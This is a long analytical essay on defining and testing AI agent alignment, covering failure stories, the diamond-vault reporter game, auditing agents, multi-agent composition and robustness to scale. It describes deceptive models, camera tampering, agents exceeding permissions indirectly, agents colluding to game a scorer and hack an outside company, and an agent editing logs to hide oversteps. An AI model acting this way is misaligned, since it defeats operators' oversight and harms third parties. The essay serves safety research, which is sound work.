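The rates in this definition apply to tasks chosen at random from the operator's ordinary work. To claim with 95% confidence that a finished agent meets them, the operator chooses 3,000 new tasks in this way and runs the agent once on each, starting every run from the same clean copy of her systems. No run may include an action outside the permissions, and the agent must complete at least 2,440 tasks. The operator may not discard any run. A run counts as a failure on both conditions if the people marking it disagree. She reports every earlier attempt along with the claim.

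An agent can meet the definition without passing this test, because the clause limits only what the operator may claim. The minimum of 2,440 completed tasks, or 81.3%, is set slightly above the required 80% to allow for luck. An agent that misses either required rate has less than a 5% chance of passing the whole test. To allow two attempts with the same confidence, the operator can use 3,688 tasks in each and raise the completion minimum slightly.

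She can collect the tasks by recording several months of real requests and replaying a random selection. If the company later gives the agent a new kind of work, the old result doesn't cover it.

The rule about disagreements is strict. If markers disagree about 0.5% of runs, as in the earlier example, they will dispute about 15 of the 3,000, and even a perfect agent will almost certainly fail. The operator should therefore check how often the markers agree on practice logs, and rewrite any disputed permissions, before she starts the test.

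## Searching for counterexamples

An agent could pass the 3,000-run test in version 6 of the scope definition and still do things its operator would call plainly misaligned. More runs wouldn't help, because the fault would be in the definition. Someone has to think of a counterexample, either a system that meets the definition but is plainly misaligned or one that fails it but is plainly fine.

Some definitions can't have counterexamples. One is "an agent is aligned if it acts appropriately". If a critic describes an agent that deletes the backups to free disk space, the definition's author can reply that this wasn't appropriate, so the agent wasn't aligned. If the operator turns out to have wanted the backups gone, the author can decide that deleting them was appropriate after all. The definition fits everyone's judgement of every case because it has no content apart from that judgement,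 so it can't help a researcher who doesn't yet know whether some behaviour is acceptable.

A perfect definition would have no counterexamples, and its text would settle each case before anyone judged the result. Version 6 mostly works this way. For example, it counts a run as a failure if a permitted test downloads a file without permission, and a critic can then argue that this verdict is too harsh.

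### Cases against a definition and cases against a method

Suppose a developer penalises an agent for every overstep in training, but the agent learns to recognise tests and oversteps freely in ordinary work. The scope definition correctly excludes this agent. The case shows that the training method is unreliable, but it gives no reason to rewrite the definition.

| Verdict of the definition | Plain judgement | What the case counts against |
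|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Misaligned | The definition, which is too loose |
| Misaligned | Fine | The definition, which is too strict |
| Misaligned | Misaligned | Any method that could produce the system |

An author who rewrites the definition in response to the last kind of case may end up lowering the standard until the method can meet it.

### Christiano's failure stories

Christiano developed a way of searching for counterexamples to alignment methods, and much of it also works on definitions. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between proposing a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. A story counts if the algorithm needs too many resources to compete, or if it leads to what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction.

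His first example is an algorithm that learns from human feedback. A developer trains one model to predict what a set of cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for actions whose videos would get high ratings. Christiano's story of its failure goes like this:

1. The predictive model comes to understand the world better than the raters do.
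2. Some plans gain influence over the world in ways that the model can predict but the raters can't see.
3. A plan could use that influence to hack the cameras, so that they show a convincing fiction.
4. The fiction looks better than any real future, so the search picks a plan that secretly gathers resources and produces it.

The search picks the video with the best rating, so the system can deceive people without anyone programming it to. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. He rejected the algorithm despite that uncertainty, because the story didn't contradict anything he knew about the world.

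Christiano tests a story by adding detail. In one story, a system designing a computing cluster could choose configuration files with security holes that nobody understands, send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, and corrupt the benchmarks used to judge the cluster. Sometimes the details expose a contradiction. In another story, a model predicted everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms, which is impossible if the computer running the simulation is part of that world. Christiano dropped this version, but the problem came back when he imagined a model that used simpler concepts still alien to people.

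If a story survives, he revises the algorithm. He told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that he first strips the story down to the simplest conditions that would still lead to disaster. He then designs an algorithm for that case alone, and only later looks for one that handles all his cases.

Searching for counterexamples saves time because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it behaves in practice. In 2021 he guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. If that didn't work, he hoped to combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment is hard.

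### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this method into a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it fails.

In their example, an AI system operates a high-security vault containing a diamond. As in the camera story, a predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow and might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A predictor that correctly forecasts the resulting video must have used information about the swap, and the problem is how to extract that information. The builder therefore adds a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

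The builder first proposes training the reporter on situations so simple that people are sure of the answers. The breaker then describes two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. In simple situations the person is right, so the two give the same answers. If the people providing the answers ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator because it copies the mistake. When the system later finds a theft that doesn't show on camera, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

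The builder next asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. The observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives wrong answers in training. The breaker replaces it with one that simulates a much more thorough person, who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well in training as the translator, but it will miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

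In the third round, the builder proposes using AI assistants to teach people about transistors and everything else the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, although techniques such as debate have trouble with arguments too long to check. The breaker replies that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If explanation requires enough extra compute, developers will build the vault's system without it.

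The builder can also search directly for the change to people's model of the world that would best help them predict the videos. But the model that predicts best might not include familiar concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict the camera's images without being able to tell whether anyone had stolen anything.

Christiano and colleagues still expected significant progress by the end of 2022. They went on to consider ways to make training favour the translator when both reporters fit the data, but found counterexamples to those too. ARC now concentrates on the estimation methods described earlier.

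All four cases are counterexamples to methods. They share one standard, that the reporter should tell people what the predictor's information implies about the diamond. If someone instead defined an honest reporter as "one whose answers a careful observer would accept", the human simulator would meet that definition while concealing a theft, so it would be a counterexample to the definition.

### When a failure story is good enough

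For Christiano and colleagues, a counterexample requires that the model understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but a thief replacing it atom by atom over many years is not, because people could disagree about whether the original diamond was still there.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments on *My research methodology* how Christiano knows when a failure story is compelling enough for him to go back to looking for an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a low bar.

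Shah pointed out that it always seems possible to tell a story in which the designers overlook some circumstance and the model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they overlooked. Christiano said that he starts from stories like this, but then asks what the rule is and why it would lead to catastrophe. He can ask for more detail on any point, but only a limited number of times before he has to accept the story. Shah replied that this takes a lot of intuition and that he didn't think he could do it himself.

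That is a weakness in a method meant for other people to use, but it matters less when the target is a definition. A definition applies to any agent, however it came about, so the critic doesn't have to work out what training would produce. The critic only has to describe a possible agent and check it against the text. People can still disagree about whether the agent is plainly misaligned, and about whether a very unlikely case justifies adding a clause.

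### Bridges and the worst case

Christiano originally called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure that people should be able to avoid whatever the facts about machine learning turn out to be. Several commenters objected. One compared it to a bridge that collapses as soon as the builders finish. Most possible bridge designs would fall down, but betting on real bridges to stay up would make money. On this view, we can infer little about what competent engineers will build from the range of conceivable failures. Another commenter replied that this assumes somebody can sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can yet sketch an equivalent design for AI.

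Christiano conceded that he wouldn't expect a bridge to survive the worst case. Some load will always be heavy enough to make it collapse. He preferred a comparison with a program that unzips files. A malicious file shouldn't be able to make the program record the user's keystrokes and send them to a remote server, and a programmer should be able to prevent this without knowing every fact about compression. It seems possible to rule out this failure entirely, because it is so different from what the program is for.

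This makes it reasonable to attempt worst-case alignment, but it doesn't show that anyone will succeed. Christiano attributed his optimism to "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

The bridge comparison is also flawed because training a system to score well is a search that will often find whatever the scoring misses, whereas wind doesn't search for weak joints. An author should therefore consider the worst case wherever the threat model includes a search for gaps, whether by an attacker or by the training process. For honest mistakes, such as misreading a permission, the average failure rate is usually enough.

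### Repairing a definition without patching it

One commenter on Christiano's post observed that his method has the same form as a technique for writing computer programs automatically. Applied to definitions, the goal is to show that

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

where x is a definition, y is a case, and P(x, y) means that x gives the right verdict on y. Checking every case at once is too hard, so the search keeps a short list. It finds a definition that works for every case on the list, looks for a new case that defeats it, adds that case, and repeats.

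Software can sometimes prove that no counterexamples to a program's correctness remain. Someone defining alignment has no such proof, and can easily end up with a definition that fits only the listed cases.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this problem in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue about the theorem that V − E + F = 2 for solids with flat faces, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube fits the theorem, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

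One of Lakatos's characters responds by redefining "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube doesn't count, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. This saves the theorem, but the next counterexample will need another redefinition. An author does the same thing by deciding after a failure that the system wasn't really an agent. Another response is to list exceptions, such as "except solids with cavities", but that doesn't exclude the picture frame, a solid with a hole through the middle, for which the sum is 0.

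The repair that Lakatos favours starts from the proof. The usual proof treats the solid as a rubber surface, removes one face and stretches the rest out flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube, because the inner surface is still closed. If the theorem covers only solids that can be flattened this way, it excludes the hollow cube for a reason, and the picture frame too. Alignment definitions seldom have proofs, but they usually rest on an assumption that the counterexample contradicts. Repairing that assumption should also deal with cases that nobody has thought of yet.

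### Automated search

Developers now use AI systems to look for misaligned behaviour in other AI systems. In July 2025, Anthropic described three auditing agents and tested them on models in which researchers had planted a problem. One agent investigates a model by talking to it, searching its training data and examining its internal state. It identified a planted hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. A different agent, which holds many varied conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted quirks.

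If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, 20 attempts would include at least one success 94% of the time. But attempts by the same agent may share blind spots, and somebody still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

*AuditBench*, from early 2026, extends this kind of test to 56 models with 14 types of planted behaviour, which the models don't disclose when asked. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help an investigating agent. Planted problems give only a rough idea of how well an auditor would find natural ones, since the researchers had to think of the planted ones first.

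When real failures are rare, most of the runs flagged by an automated search can be false positives. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10 of 10,000 runs, and an auditor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the clean runs. It will flag about 109 runs, of which 9 contain a real overstep. Reading 109 logs is still much less work than reading 10,000, but the share of runs flagged is a poor estimate of the failure rate.

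An automated auditor also needs a definition before it can classify what it finds. Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one model act out scenarios with the model under test and another score the transcripts. In some scenarios, models tried to report their employer for obviously harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. The attempt is a failure under the scope definition if the agent lacks permission to contact outsiders, but it might be an honest mistake under intent alignment.

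Christiano told Filan that searching for dangerous inputs is worthwhile but not sufficient, because some may be very hard to find. He suggested letting the searcher change the model's internal state directly, to see what the model would do if an input put it in that state. This is difficult because almost any action is right in some situation, and it may be unclear what situation an artificial state represents.

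### A procedure with a stopping rule

The author of a definition can organise the search as follows:

1. Freeze the wording, then ask people who didn't write it to describe agents that it might misjudge.
2. Have one person decide from the text alone whether each agent meets the definition, and have others say whether the agent is plainly misaligned. Neither should see the other's answer.
3. If both verdicts are "misaligned", file the case against any method that could produce such an agent. If the verdicts differ, ask up to five questions about the details, and keep the case if it is still coherent.
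4. Identify the assumption in the definition that the case contradicts, and change that.
5. Test the new wording on every earlier case and on at least two new ones that the author didn't have in mind while writing it.
6. Stop when three people have each spent two days on the same wording without finding a clear counterexample. Any change to the wording restarts the count.

The author should also reconsider the whole approach if three repairs in a row each deal with only one case. That suggests the definition has the wrong target or object, which adding clauses won't fix.

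The numbers are arbitrary, but choosing them in advance stops an author from ending the search when it becomes inconvenient. A search that finds nothing is also better evidence if the searchers are good at finding counterexamples. The author can test this by giving them older versions of the definition with known faults, much as Anthropic planted problems in models. Someone who doesn't notice that an idle agent satisfies version 2 probably won't find a subtler fault in version 6.

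This rule matches the middle of a scale that another commenter proposed to Christiano. At the lower end, people stop once failure no longer seems the most likely outcome. In the middle, they stop when they can't think of a plausible failure. At the upper end, they also want a written argument, with concrete premises, that the scheme won't fail. An author should aim for the upper end if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

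### Instructions left for another program

Suppose an agent has permission to edit any file in the billing folder but no permission to delete backups. The server is short of disk space. The agent reads the settings of a nightly clean-up program and finds that the program deletes everything listed in a certain file in the billing folder. The agent adds the backups to that list, finishes its task, and stops running at 16:00. The clean-up program deletes the backups at 02:00.

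An agent that did this in every run could meet version 6, because it had permission to edit the file and the log had closed ten hours earlier. It also didn't start the clean-up program, so the deletion isn't one of its actions. The behaviour is plainly misaligned, so the case counts against the definition.

A rule against editing that particular file would be a patch, because the agent could leave a comment asking another AI agent to delete the backups instead. The mistaken assumption is in version 2, where an agent can affect the world only by acting directly or through something that it starts. Version 7 drops that assumption by adding this clause:

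An action is also outside the permissions if it would foreseeably lead another program or agent to perform an operation that the permissions do not cover and that would not otherwise happen. The operator may permit the agent to cause an operation indirectly without permitting the agent to perform it directly. An effect is foreseeable if a competent person who knew the task and everything the agent had read would expect it. The people marking the run judge foreseeability from the log up to that action, without knowing what happened later.

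The clause depends on what was foreseeable because almost any edit could have some remote bad effect. Hiding the outcome from the markers keeps them from judging in hindsight. It also means they don't have to wait until 02:00, and the agent fails even if the clean-up program crashes before deleting anything.

The second sentence came from the opposite kind of case, in which an ordinary repair would otherwise count as an overstep. If an agent that may not email customers repairs broken invoicing code, the billing program will start emailing them again. The operator can now write "The agent may repair code that emails invoices to customers."

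| What the agent does | Plain judgement | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the backups to the clean-up list | Misaligned | Passes | Fails |
| Leaves a comment asking another agent to delete them | Misaligned | Passes | Fails |
| Repairs the invoicing code, with the new permission | Fine | Passes | Passes |
| Renames a file and crashes a program it had no reason to know about | Fine | Passes | Passes |
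| Lies to the person who set the task, so that she deletes the backups | Misaligned | Passes | Passes |

The clause makes runs more work to judge, because a program can no longer judge all of them by comparing the log with the rules. A program can still reduce the work by picking out the actions that leave something for other software to read, but people have to judge those actions. They will disagree more often about what was foreseeable than about whether a rule covers an action, and each disagreement counts as a failure.

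The last row of the table is still a counterexample. If the clause were extended to cover people, it would be too broad, because it would also forbid the agent to recommend a deletion honestly and leave the decision to the operator. She could instead require every message to be accurate, but someone would then have to check them. Until she adds such a rule, she should list deception of people as a known gap in version 7.

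## Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Version 7 of the scope definition applies to one agent at a time, but a company may run hundreds of copies of a good agent alongside other software. The question of composition, whether a property of the parts still holds for the whole, comes up in three forms. An operator may run one agent many times, so that rare failures add up. She may join different systems, such as an agent that writes reports and a program that publishes them. Or she may run many agents that exchange messages, so each agent's behaviour may depend on what the others do.

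### Adding up rare failures

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent work at the same time, and each oversteps in 0.1% of its runs, independently of the rest. If a joint run means one run by every member of the group, the share of joint runs with at least one overstep is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

All 1,000 agents meet version 7, yet the group oversteps in more than half of its runs. The group would overstep in at most 0.1% of runs only if each agent did so in no more than about one run in a million. An operator would need about three million runs without overstepping to show that an agent met that limit.

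Copies of one model probably won't fail independently, because they have the same training and blind spots. The next table keeps each agent's failure rate at 0.1% and varies how much of it comes from a cause that affects every copy at once.

| Source of the failures | At least one agent oversteps | All 1,000 overstep |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | Practically never |
| Half independent, half shared | 39% | 0.05% |
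| All shared | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every row averages one overstep per joint run. Correlation makes a clean joint run more likely, but it also makes mass failure far more likely. The operator should worry most about independent failures if a single overstep can delete the only backups, and about shared failures if the damage requires several agents to fail together. For example, if an agent and its reviewer each fail in 0.1% of cases, both will fail in one case in a million if their failures are independent, but in one case in a thousand if they have identical blind spots.

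One agent's overstep can also cause others. Suppose each overstep leads m further agents to overstep on average. For m below 1, a single initial failure then produces a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

oversteps. With m = 0.9, that is 10. The chance of at least one overstep is still 63%, because nothing spreads until some agent fails first, but the average agent now oversteps in about 1% of its runs, ten times its rate alone. If m is well above 1, one failure can spread through most of the group. An operator who tests her agents one at a time learns nothing about m.

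### Universal composability

Cryptographers have known for decades that protocols that are secure on their own can fail when combined. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* gives an example in which a prover convinces a verifier that she knows a secret, without revealing it. The prover can solve any puzzle of a certain kind, but the verifier can't solve any. At the end of the protocol, she sends him a puzzle. If he solves it, she reveals the secret, and if he doesn't, she solves a puzzle of his choice. A single run is safe because he can't solve her puzzle. But if he has two runs going at once, he can give a wrong answer in the first, ask her to solve the puzzle from the second, and then submit her solution in the second. She then reveals the secret, even though she followed the rules in both runs.

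One response is to write a separate definition for each combination, but such definitions become more and more complicated and cover only the combinations that somebody thought of. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, instead defines security for a single protocol, strictly enough that it survives in any surroundings. For a sealed-bid auction, the definition works like this:

1. Describe an ideal version, in which all the bidders give their bids to a perfectly trustworthy auctioneer, who announces only the result.
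2. Take the real protocol, in which the bidders exchange encrypted messages and have no such auctioneer, and let an attacker interfere with it.
3. Add an environment, which is a program that represents everything else going on, including other auctions. It chooses the bids, sees the results, and can exchange information with the attacker at any moment.
4. Swap the real protocol for the ideal version, and the attacker for a simulator that can do only what a dishonest bidder could do when dealing with the trusted auctioneer.
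5. Call the protocol secure if every attacker has a simulator for which no environment can tell the two situations apart, except with negligible advantage.

Any harm an attacker can do to the real auction could then also happen in the ideal one. Someone analysing a larger system can therefore replace the protocol with its ideal version and reason about the rest, as *Universal Composability is Robust Compilation* (2019) explains.

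The definition needs an ideal version because a list of desirable properties may omit one that matters only in combination. In an auction, a digital envelope should hide the bid until the bidder opens it and stop her changing it once it is sealed. Some envelopes do both but let a rival turn her sealed bid into another sealed bid one unit higher, without learning either number. They lack independence between bids, a property that can't come up when there is only one envelope. In the ideal version, bidders give their bids to a trusted auctioneer and a rival couldn't do this, so comparing the envelopes with that version exposes the fault even if nobody has thought of independence.

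The scope definition could also have an ideal version, namely the same agent behind a perfect gatekeeper that blocks every action outside its permissions. Nobody can describe a comparable ideal for "aligned with human values". Even for the scope definition, though, the limit on total error is less useful than it is in cryptography. When an analyst replaces n copies with ideal ones, the total difference is at most n times the difference for one copy. If the difference for one copy is 2⁻⁴⁰, then 1,000 copies differ from the ideal by at most about one in a billion, but if it is 0.1%, the limit for 1,000 copies is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

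Any fault in the ideal is also a fault in the real system. Suppose a company wants to keep each customer's spending private. One agent may publish total sales by region, and another the number of customers by region. If a region has only one customer, anyone who reads both reports knows what that customer spent. A perfect gatekeeper on each agent would let both reports through. Version 7 also passes both agents if neither has read anything about the other's task, because neither could have foreseen the result.

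### Experiments on combined models

Early evidence that safe models can cause harm when combined came from deliberate misuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, divided harmful projects between models and succeeded much more often than with any one of those models alone. The strongest model never has to produce anything harmful itself. The scope definition doesn't cover this case because its threat model excludes malicious users.

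In ordinary business use, nobody in the group is trying to cause harm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of agents running the same model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Ten of the 12 tasks asked for a consultancy proposal on a business problem, such as raising a regional bank's profits. Real companies had tackled these problems in ways that led to US federal enforcement action. The other two tasks asked for software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories drew more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

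The researchers scored business results and ethics separately. An AI judge scored the ethics of the proposals against principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic uses in training. For the software, the researchers measured the share of misinformation recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed. On average, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics.

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap on the judge's seven-point scale fell from 2.92 points to 2.27. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

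The transcripts suggest two causes. First, a manager agent split each job into pieces, and the agents working on narrow pieces, such as financial projections, mostly ignored ethics because nobody had written it into their instructions. Second, agents that did object had little effect. Colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, a reviewer approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although the reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

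A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, closed most of the gap on two of the three kinds of task. These are the differences in ethics score between a single agent and a team, from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Opus 4.5 was more ethical on news recommendations both alone and in a team, so the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. One scored low on ethics even alone, and the other struggled to follow the team's instructions. The experiment shows that good behaviour can disappear when a model joins a team, but not how often this happens in general. The researchers also chose tasks that set profit against ethics, which makes a gap easier to find.

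Großmann summarises several other studies from 2026. De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform can drive a population of agents towards the opposite of what each prefers by default. Nakamura and colleagues found that agents with a shared goal began to pursue conflicting ones when they could talk privately, although they didn't always act on their talk of collusion. Bajaj and colleagues substantially changed a group's decisions just by changing the order in which the agents interacted. Großmann concedes that none of this research establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

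### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

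The agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that one agent set up the main message board on 8 July and over 50 had joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Their main project was to trick the program that scored the test. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scoring worked, and about 700 of them took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it.

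Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, including the one that argued for continuing because its peers were doing so. Another paused because it lacked authorisation to attack an outside company. A third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as permission. Some agents risked their own test results to gather information for the group. OpenAI lists agents' tendency to adopt each other's goals among the causes of the incident, and is now building training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

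A few agents refused to take part. METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human, but none that tried to. The effort was also pointless, because the agents already had the answers they needed and were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it in a summary with the same title. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the classification of motives.

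Under several definitions, each attacker would have counted as misaligned individually. The verdicts in this table are inferred from each definition's wording, on the assumption that the agents' permissions covered only their assigned tasks.

| Definition | Joined, knowing it was out of scope | Joined after taking "GO" as permission | Refused, told nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, version 7 | Fails | Fails | No overstep |
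| "Behaves as intended" | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Intent alignment | Fails | Arguably an honest mistake | Unclear |
| Social judiciousness | Depends on the harm done | Depends on the harm done | Passes |
| Takeover avoidance | Depends on its aim | Depends on its aim | Passes |

The agent that posted "GO" also fails Version 7, even if it never accessed Hugging Face, because the post would foreseeably lead another agent to overstep. Every agent that wrote on the board fails too, because none had permission to. So the incident isn't a good example of aligned parts forming a misaligned whole. It is closer to the case in which one overstep causes others, and the group got much further than any member could have alone.

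Social judiciousness applies better to the group than to the individual, because an agent that contributed one harmless-looking clue may have done no measurable harm. The silence is also easier to see in the group as a whole. Version 7 doesn't require any particular agent to raise the alarm, but an operator would reasonably expect a warning from at least one of the 1,200 agents.

### Großmann's claim and a reply

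Großmann concludes that alignment does not compose, meaning that aligned systems may not form an aligned group. He argues that if alignment is supposed to justify releasing a model, it has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If groups need a separate notion of alignment, the guarantee for a single model does not extend to them. The same problem arises when the group deals with people and institutions. For example, an office that considers public comments may rely on the effort of writing them to limit how many it receives. Thousands of agents could each send a reasonable comment on behalf of a different person and overwhelm the office.

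Großmann is right that good behaviour by each agent doesn't guarantee a good result for the group. The auction and the puzzles show the same thing about cryptographic protocols, but Canetti responded by finding a stronger definition that does compose. Many tasks can't meet that definition unless the participants share some trusted set-up. Shen and colleagues make a narrower claim than Großmann, that alignment doesn't compose "by default". They leave open that people could design a team to preserve the constraints that matter.

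For the scope definition, a simple version of this is possible. If agent i oversteps in a fraction pᵢ of joint runs, then

Pr[at least one of n agents oversteps] ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This holds no matter how the failures are correlated. If five agents each overstep in at most 0.02% of runs, the group oversteps in at most 0.1%. But each rate has to be the agent's rate inside the group. Testing an agent alone gives that rate only if the other agents can't affect its behaviour, which depends on limiting how they interact. OpenAI mistakenly thought it had isolated its agents, so it would have used the wrong rates.

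The inequality also covers only failures that belong to a particular agent, so it doesn't help with the two sales reports, where neither agent overstepped. A rule about the combination can deal with those if one operator controls both agents. Großmann's argument is strongest where nobody has that control, as with the comments, because then nobody can state the interface or limit what passes through it.

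### Adding a clause for groups

Version 8 adds:

A group is a set of agents that the operator runs at the same time and that share a task, file, server or channel. Before each joint run, the operator lists the channels the agents may use to communicate, writes any rules that apply to their combined actions, and gives those rules to every agent. Agents are not permitted to use any other channel, and no agent can grant a permission to another. A joint run lasts at most two hours. A group is aligned on a set of tasks if it completes its task in at least 80% of its joint runs, and if at most 0.1% of those runs include an action outside a member's permissions or a combination of actions that breaks a group rule. To claim this, the operator tests the whole group in 3,000 joint runs, on the same terms as for a single agent.

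The operator in the sales example could write, "The agents together may not publish both total sales and customer numbers for a region with fewer than ten customers." A program can check this rule against the agents' combined logs. Every agent receives the group rules because the teams that Shen and colleagues studied lost sight of ethics when a manager divided up the work. A manager agent can still assign tasks, but only within the permissions people have already granted.

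The definition counts agents that share a server as a group, so that an operator can't treat them as separate just because she never meant them to communicate. Under this definition, OpenAI's agents would have been a group from the start.

| What happens | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports together reveal one customer's spending | Both agents pass | The group fails, if a rule covers it |
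| 1,000 agents each overstep independently in 0.1% of runs | All pass | The group fails |
| An agent oversteps because another agent told it to | That run fails | The joint run fails |
| Agents with different operators overwhelm a public office | All pass | Not covered |

Testing a group of five agents together takes 15,000 agent runs. Testing them separately would take about 75,000, because showing that each agent oversteps in at most 0.02% of runs requires about 15,000 clean runs per agent. Separate tests would also miss anything that happens only when the agents work together. For a group of 1,000, the joint test takes three million agent runs. Few operators could afford that, so most would have to use smaller groups that share nothing with each other.

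## Whether the definition survives more capable systems

The operator will eventually replace the model inside her agent with a stronger one. She will then have to repeat her tests, because version 8 of the scope definition supports claims only about the finished agents she tested. But new tests may not be enough, since some of the definition's clauses may exclude bad behaviour only while agents are too weak to get around them.

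The clause on indirect effects depends on what a competent person would foresee, so it is reliable only if the agent can't foresee more than the people marking its runs. Suppose a future agent understands the company's software better than any engineer. It could swap two lines in a settings file, knowing that this will make the backup program delete its own archive at the end of the month. The run would pass, because no competent person would expect the deletion.

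### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) suggests asking whether a plan for an AI system would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if the system's abilities changed.

A plan is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the system being too weak to do something. Garrabrant's test is to imagine that the system has maximised whatever it is optimising for. In one of his examples, developers add restrictions so that the best way to reach the system's goal has a side effect they like, but a stronger version finds a way around the restrictions. For instance, an agent rewarded for closing customer complaints might fix real bugs because it can close a complaint only after changing the code. A stronger agent might close complaints by adding a blank line, which also counts as a change.

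A plan is robust to scaling down if it doesn't depend on the system being powerful enough. Garrabrant imagines a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts on its predictions. If it builds many predictions on earlier ones, small errors may compound. A chain of 100 independent steps, each right 99% of the time, is right throughout only 37% of the time, and the system could end up pursuing what looks like a random goal. The scope definition does fairly well here. An agent too weak to understand its permissions will overstep or leave tasks unfinished, so the definition correctly excludes it.

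An alignment plan is robust to relative scale if it works even when some parts of the system are much more powerful than others. If one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. One commenter on Garrabrant's post doubted that this kind of robustness is as fundamental as the other two, because parts trained in the same way should have similar abilities. That seems plausible for two networks that train against each other. But an operator could easily upgrade her agent and keep last year's program that selects which logged actions people should review.

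Alignment researchers have also disagreed about scaling down. It can look like a complaint about solutions that work only for a perfect system, and nobody has such a solution. Its defenders apply it more widely, to any argument that one kind of research would be enough if people did it perfectly. For example, some people argue that complete interpretability, the ability to understand everything a model computes, would let them catch every problem in time. This argument fails if interpretability is merely very good, because a problem might be in the part nobody understands.

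A critic replied that Garrabrant was asking about imperfect AI systems, whereas this discussion is about imperfect methods, and that it's hard to imagine a flawed method still working. The defence was that nobody expects a flawed method to work perfectly, but an argument that needs a nearly perfect method is a poor reason to neglect the alternatives.

The critic is right about what Garrabrant wrote, but the wider question is more useful for judging a definition. If the people checking the logs miss half of all oversteps at random, the upper bound on the failure rate only doubles. But an agent that can edit the log can delete the entries that record its oversteps, so the bound is meaningless.

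### Carlsmith's stricter standards

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a more modest goal than a definition that works at every level of ability. He counts the problem as solved if people have built superintelligent agents, can safely get them to use their main beneficial abilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have not lost control. "Superintelligent" means vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task. People lose control if AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended become the dominant actors on the planet.

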